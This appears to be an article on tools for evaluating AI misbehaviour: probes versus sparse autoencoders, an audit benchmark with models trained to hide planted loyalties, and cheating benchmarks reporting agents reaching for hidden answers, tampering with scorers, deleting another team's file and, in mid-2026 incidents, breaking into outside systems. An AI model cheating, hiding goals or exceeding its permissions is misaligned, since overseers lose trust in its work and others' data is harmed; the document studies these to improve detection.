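The list was much less useful for forecasting a serious case. If none of the 44 cases had done serious damage to an outside organisation, the 95% upper limit on the share that would do so is about 7%, so the chance of at least one serious case among the next 44 could be anywhere from zero to 95%. The list may also have been incomplete. Transformer reports that detecting the unwanted behaviour took at least several days in each of the mid-2026 cases, and months in some. METR has since urged AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious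 ones, according to The Decoder.

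## Simple and elaborate tools for evaluating AI behaviour, compared

Developers can look for misbehaviour in a model before release with simple tools, such as a fixed test on which they count failures, or with elaborate ones that analyse the model's internals or use AI agents to investigate it. Since 2025, several research groups have compared such tools on the same task. Most of these comparisons measured how well a tool detects or finds a behaviour, not how well it forecasts how often the behaviour will occur.

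### Linear probes and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe is a weighted sum of a model's activations:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b.

Here h₁ to h_d are the activations at one point in the network. The developer fits the weights and b to labelled examples, such as prompts marked harmful or harmless. Logistic regression, the usual fitting method, converts the score to a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−score)). The probe takes little compute and requires no assumptions about mechanism, but it has many parameters (4,001 for 4,000 activations), so developers usually penalise large weights to limit overfitting.

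A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. It calculates

f = ReLU(Wh + c) and ĥ = Df + e,

where f lists how active each feature is and ĥ is a reconstruction of the original activations h. In a standard version, training reduces

|h − ĥ|² + λ × (sum of the values in f).

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. A dictionary can hold tens of thousands of features, and researchers hope each one represents something a person would recognise, such as a topic or a tone of voice. Training an SAE takes a lot of text but no labels.

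To detect harmful prompts, a developer might pick the 20 features that differ most between harmful and harmless examples and fit a weight to each. This means fitting 21 parameters instead of 4,001, so the more elaborate tool should have lower variance when labels are scarce. It might also work better under distribution shift, if its features represent real concepts rather than accidents of the training examples. But if the dictionary has no feature for harmful intent, or the reconstruction loses that information, changing the weights cannot recover the missing information.

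### Tests with scarce data and new attacks

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) tested this reasoning by comparing probes built on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features with simple methods on over a hundred datasets, under four difficult conditions: few examples, one class much rarer than the other, wrong labels, and distribution shift. On average across the datasets, logistic regression on the raw activations did better than the SAE probes in all four conditions.

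SAE probes beat the plain methods on some datasets. With so many comparisons, a few wins could be luck, and a developer benefits from a win only by knowing beforehand which method to use. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tested whether adding SAE probes to a collection of plain methods improved its overall performance, and found no consistent gain. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels say that promising early results for SAEs kept disappearing once they looked hard for a strong baseline. They also warn that how well an SAE reconstructs its input may be a poor guide to its usefulness.

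Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result in 2025 on a task closer to safety monitoring. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, then tested them on new kinds of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals). Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect and SAE probes did worse, although the team had expected SAE probes to depend less on accidental patterns in the training data. Partly because of this result, the team gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

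*AxBench* (2025) also covers steering, which means pushing a model to bring a chosen concept into its answers. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best. For detecting concepts, one of the best methods was to take the model's average activations on examples with the concept and subtract its average activations on examples without it. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did poorly on both tasks.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that this benchmark underestimated SAEs. When they used labelled examples to choose and name the features, steering with SAEs worked almost as well as LoRA, a standard way of fine-tuning a model by training a small set of extra weights. The earlier failure may therefore have come partly from picking the wrong features. However, this method requires labels, and one of the main attractions of SAEs was that they didn't need them.

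Other interpretability researchers have drawn different conclusions. Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, argues in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* for judging methods by measurable tasks on today's models. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) still describes SAEs as a valuable tool.

### Auditing models with planted behaviours

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested tools on the harder job of finding a behaviour that the auditor does not know about. The researchers built 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation, and trained them not to admit the behaviour when asked. An AI agent then investigated each model with different sets of tools, so the researchers could measure how much each tool helped.

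The most effective tools used other language models to write varied prompts for the model under investigation. Tools that read a model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that used only prompts and answers. Some tools did well when the researchers tested them alone but did not improve the agent's results. A tool's clue is useful only if the investigator notices it, works out what it means and tests the idea, so a good score in isolation can overstate the tool's value.

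Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The agent found behaviours more easily in models trained on invented documents than in models trained on examples of the behaviour, and audits were harder when models had been trained more thoroughly not to confess. A developer can't know which of these cases a naturally occurring fault will resemble.

### Two measurements of cheating

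Even a plain count of failures may not carry over from one test to another. In late 2026, two organisations published rates at which AI agents cheat on tasks. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security startup Gray Swan, gives the average share of runs in which each model cheated across 25 scenarios. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, averages results from ten categories of task. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1% of the time in Gray Swan's test and 11.2% in CheatBench.

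One of the ten categories is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Its score is how far a model shifts its probability estimates towards the user's view, rather than a share of runs, so the table omits it and averages the other nine.

| Model | Gray Swan | CheatBench, nine categories | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 11% | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% | 49% | 3.5 |
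| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 85% | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 82% | 1.3 |

The gap for Opus 5.5 is unlikely to be due to chance. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Gray Swan's figure. The interval for CheatBench's figure is roughly 8% to 14%, assuming the runs are independent.

The two tests' results are more consistent on how models compare. In both, Opus 5.5 has the lowest rate of the four models and Opus 5 the next lowest, but the order of the other two differs. The improvement from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 is also similar, a factor of 3.4 in Gray Swan's test and 4.3 in CheatBench. The previous-rate baseline would have overestimated Opus 5.5's rates by those factors. In CheatBench's first published results, which did not include Opus 5.5, every model cheated between 48.2% and 81.5% of the time, according to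 Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026).

A one-parameter model can convert cheating rates from one test to the other. For all four models, the odds of cheating (the chance of cheating divided by the chance of not cheating) are between 2.7 and 5.8 times as high in CheatBench as in Gray Swan's test. The geometric mean of this ratio for the three models other than Opus 5.5 is 4.4. Multiplying Opus 5.5's odds in Gray Swan's test by 4.4 gives a forecast of 16% for CheatBench, which is wrong by a factor of 1.4. Using Gray Swan's rate unchanged would be wrong by a factor of 2.8. But four models are too few to show that the conversion would work for other models.

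### Why the rates differ

For Opus 5.5, much of the gap comes from mathematics. In the mathematics tasks, the agent has to work on an unsolved problem, and a page or registry in its workspace leads to an archive that supposedly contains a proof. Opus 5.5 cheated in 62% of these runs. It cheated in 10% to 20% of the runs in three other categories and in none in the remaining five. Its average over these eight categories is 5%, well within Gray Swan's interval. Weighting every run equally, rather than every category, would raise its overall rate to about 14%, assuming one run of each task.

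Opus 5 still averages 44% when mathematics is excluded, so mathematics does not explain its result. A more likely reason is that honest work cannot succeed in several CheatBench categories. The protein design checker accepts only the sequences in a colleague's hidden file, and the jigsaw checker rejects the true number of pieces. The writing checker gives its better verdict only to near-copies of another candidate's text, and Opus 5 cheated every time in that category. Gray Swan describes its own scenarios as ordinary tasks.

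The definitions of cheating also differ. Phan and colleagues mostly look for attempts to get at a hidden answer. In the mathematics tasks, reading the first few lines of the planted proof counts as cheating, even if the agent admits it or later rejects the proof. As Faisal describes it, Gray Swan counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using, which an agent could do without ever seeking a hidden answer.

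Small changes to the instructions can matter more than the choice of test. Phan and colleagues repeated their tests on four models, adding a short reminder to the end of each prompt.

| Reminder | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 46% | 37% | 75% |
| To do its own work | 4% | 16% | 22% | 80% |
| Not to cheat | 3% | 13% | 17% | 59% |

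Either reminder reversed the order of the first three models, so even a ranking may not hold for a company that words its instructions differently. In a separate chess test, GPT-6 Astra cheated in 18 of 20 games when asked to beat the best chess programs, and in 3 of 20 when one sentence was changed to remove that request.

The software that connects a model to its tools also has a large effect on cheating. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 41.6% of runs with Meta's own software and 96.6% with a general-purpose alternative. Agents that showed signs of suspecting a test did not cheat less.

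Graders add errors of their own. If a grader catches a share s of the runs with cheating and wrongly flags a share f of the honest ones, a true rate r produces a measured rate of

sr + f(1 − r).

If s is 90% and f is 3%, a measured rate of 4.1% implies a true rate of only 1.3%, while a measured rate of 11.2% implies a true rate of 9.4%. False alarms therefore distort scores most for the most honest models.

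In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared three ways to detect cheating on programming tasks: extra tests hidden from the agent, a check for edits to the test files, and a language model that judges the agent's work. The language model was highly effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests added little. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) argues that human and AI judges may be unreliable, and instead plants shortcuts whose use a program can detect. This makes the count of cheating more reliable, but only for the planted shortcuts.

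Government testers are also cautious about their own figures. The US standards agency NIST had people confirm each case of cheating it reported, but warns that its figures show what its tool detected, not how a model behaves in general. The UK's AI Security Institute counts actions that go outside a task's scope or break its explicit rules, and calls its rates lower bounds. It also warns that the harm from cheating could grow as models become more capable, even if the rate stays the same, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

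None of these rates is a forecast for ordinary use, because the testers chose the situations. A forecaster would need

cheating per task = opportunities per task × chance of cheating at each opportunity.

If 1 task in 500 offered an opportunity to cheat like those in the tests, the two rates for Opus 5.5 would imply cheating on about 1 task in 12,000 or 1 in 4,500. But TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's view that agents meet such opportunities many times a day. With ten independent opportunities a day, even the lower rate of 4.1% gives a 34% chance of at least one dishonest action daily. The number of opportunities is therefore a much larger source of uncertainty than the difference between the two tests' rates.

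That number can also change as models improve. Phan and colleagues found that two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came across fewer of the planted clues than newer agents and acted on a smaller share of those they found. An older model's low rate may partly reflect a failure to notice the shortcut, so that rate may be a poor basis for forecasting its successor's behaviour.

### Finding an unknown failure and measuring a known one

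An auditor looking for an unknown failure needs only one clear example, and can use any prompts that make it more likely. If a set of prompts triggers the failure 5% of the time, trying 59 of them gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the failure occurs in 1 in 100,000 ordinary conversations, random sampling would take about 300,000 conversations for the same chance. As with red teaming, though, measuring the rate in ordinary use requires a representative sample and a grader with known error rates.

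AuditBench's results favour elaborate searches with varied prompts for discovering problems, but they don't show that such searches can estimate a rate. The probe experiments concern failures that developers can already define, because a linear probe needs labelled examples. They support trying a linear probe first when monitoring a known problem, but they leave open whether SAEs could reveal a problem that nobody has labelled. The cheating trackers measure rates for known kinds of cheating, so Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the planned opportunities to cheat.

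The mid-2026 incidents showed how evaluations can fail to discover a problem. Anthropic reported in September that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment as severe as its models showed when they broke into outside systems. It has since added tests specifically for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. A simple test can measure a failure once people know about it, but it may miss new variants. Mantas Mazeika, who co-wrote *CheatBench*, said in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* that smarter agents may find unexpected ways around restrictions.

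Estimating a rate with a good detector also takes more work than the detector's accuracy suggests. Suppose a probe flags 1,000 of a million conversations. Staff read 100 of the flagged ones and find that 40 are harmful, which implies about 400 harmful conversations among those flagged. They also read 1,000 unflagged conversations and find no harm. By the rule of three, the probe could have missed up to about 3,000 harmful conversations, so the total could be from about 400 to 3,400. To bring the upper limit on missed cases down to 400, staff would have to read about 7,500 unflagged conversations without finding any harm.
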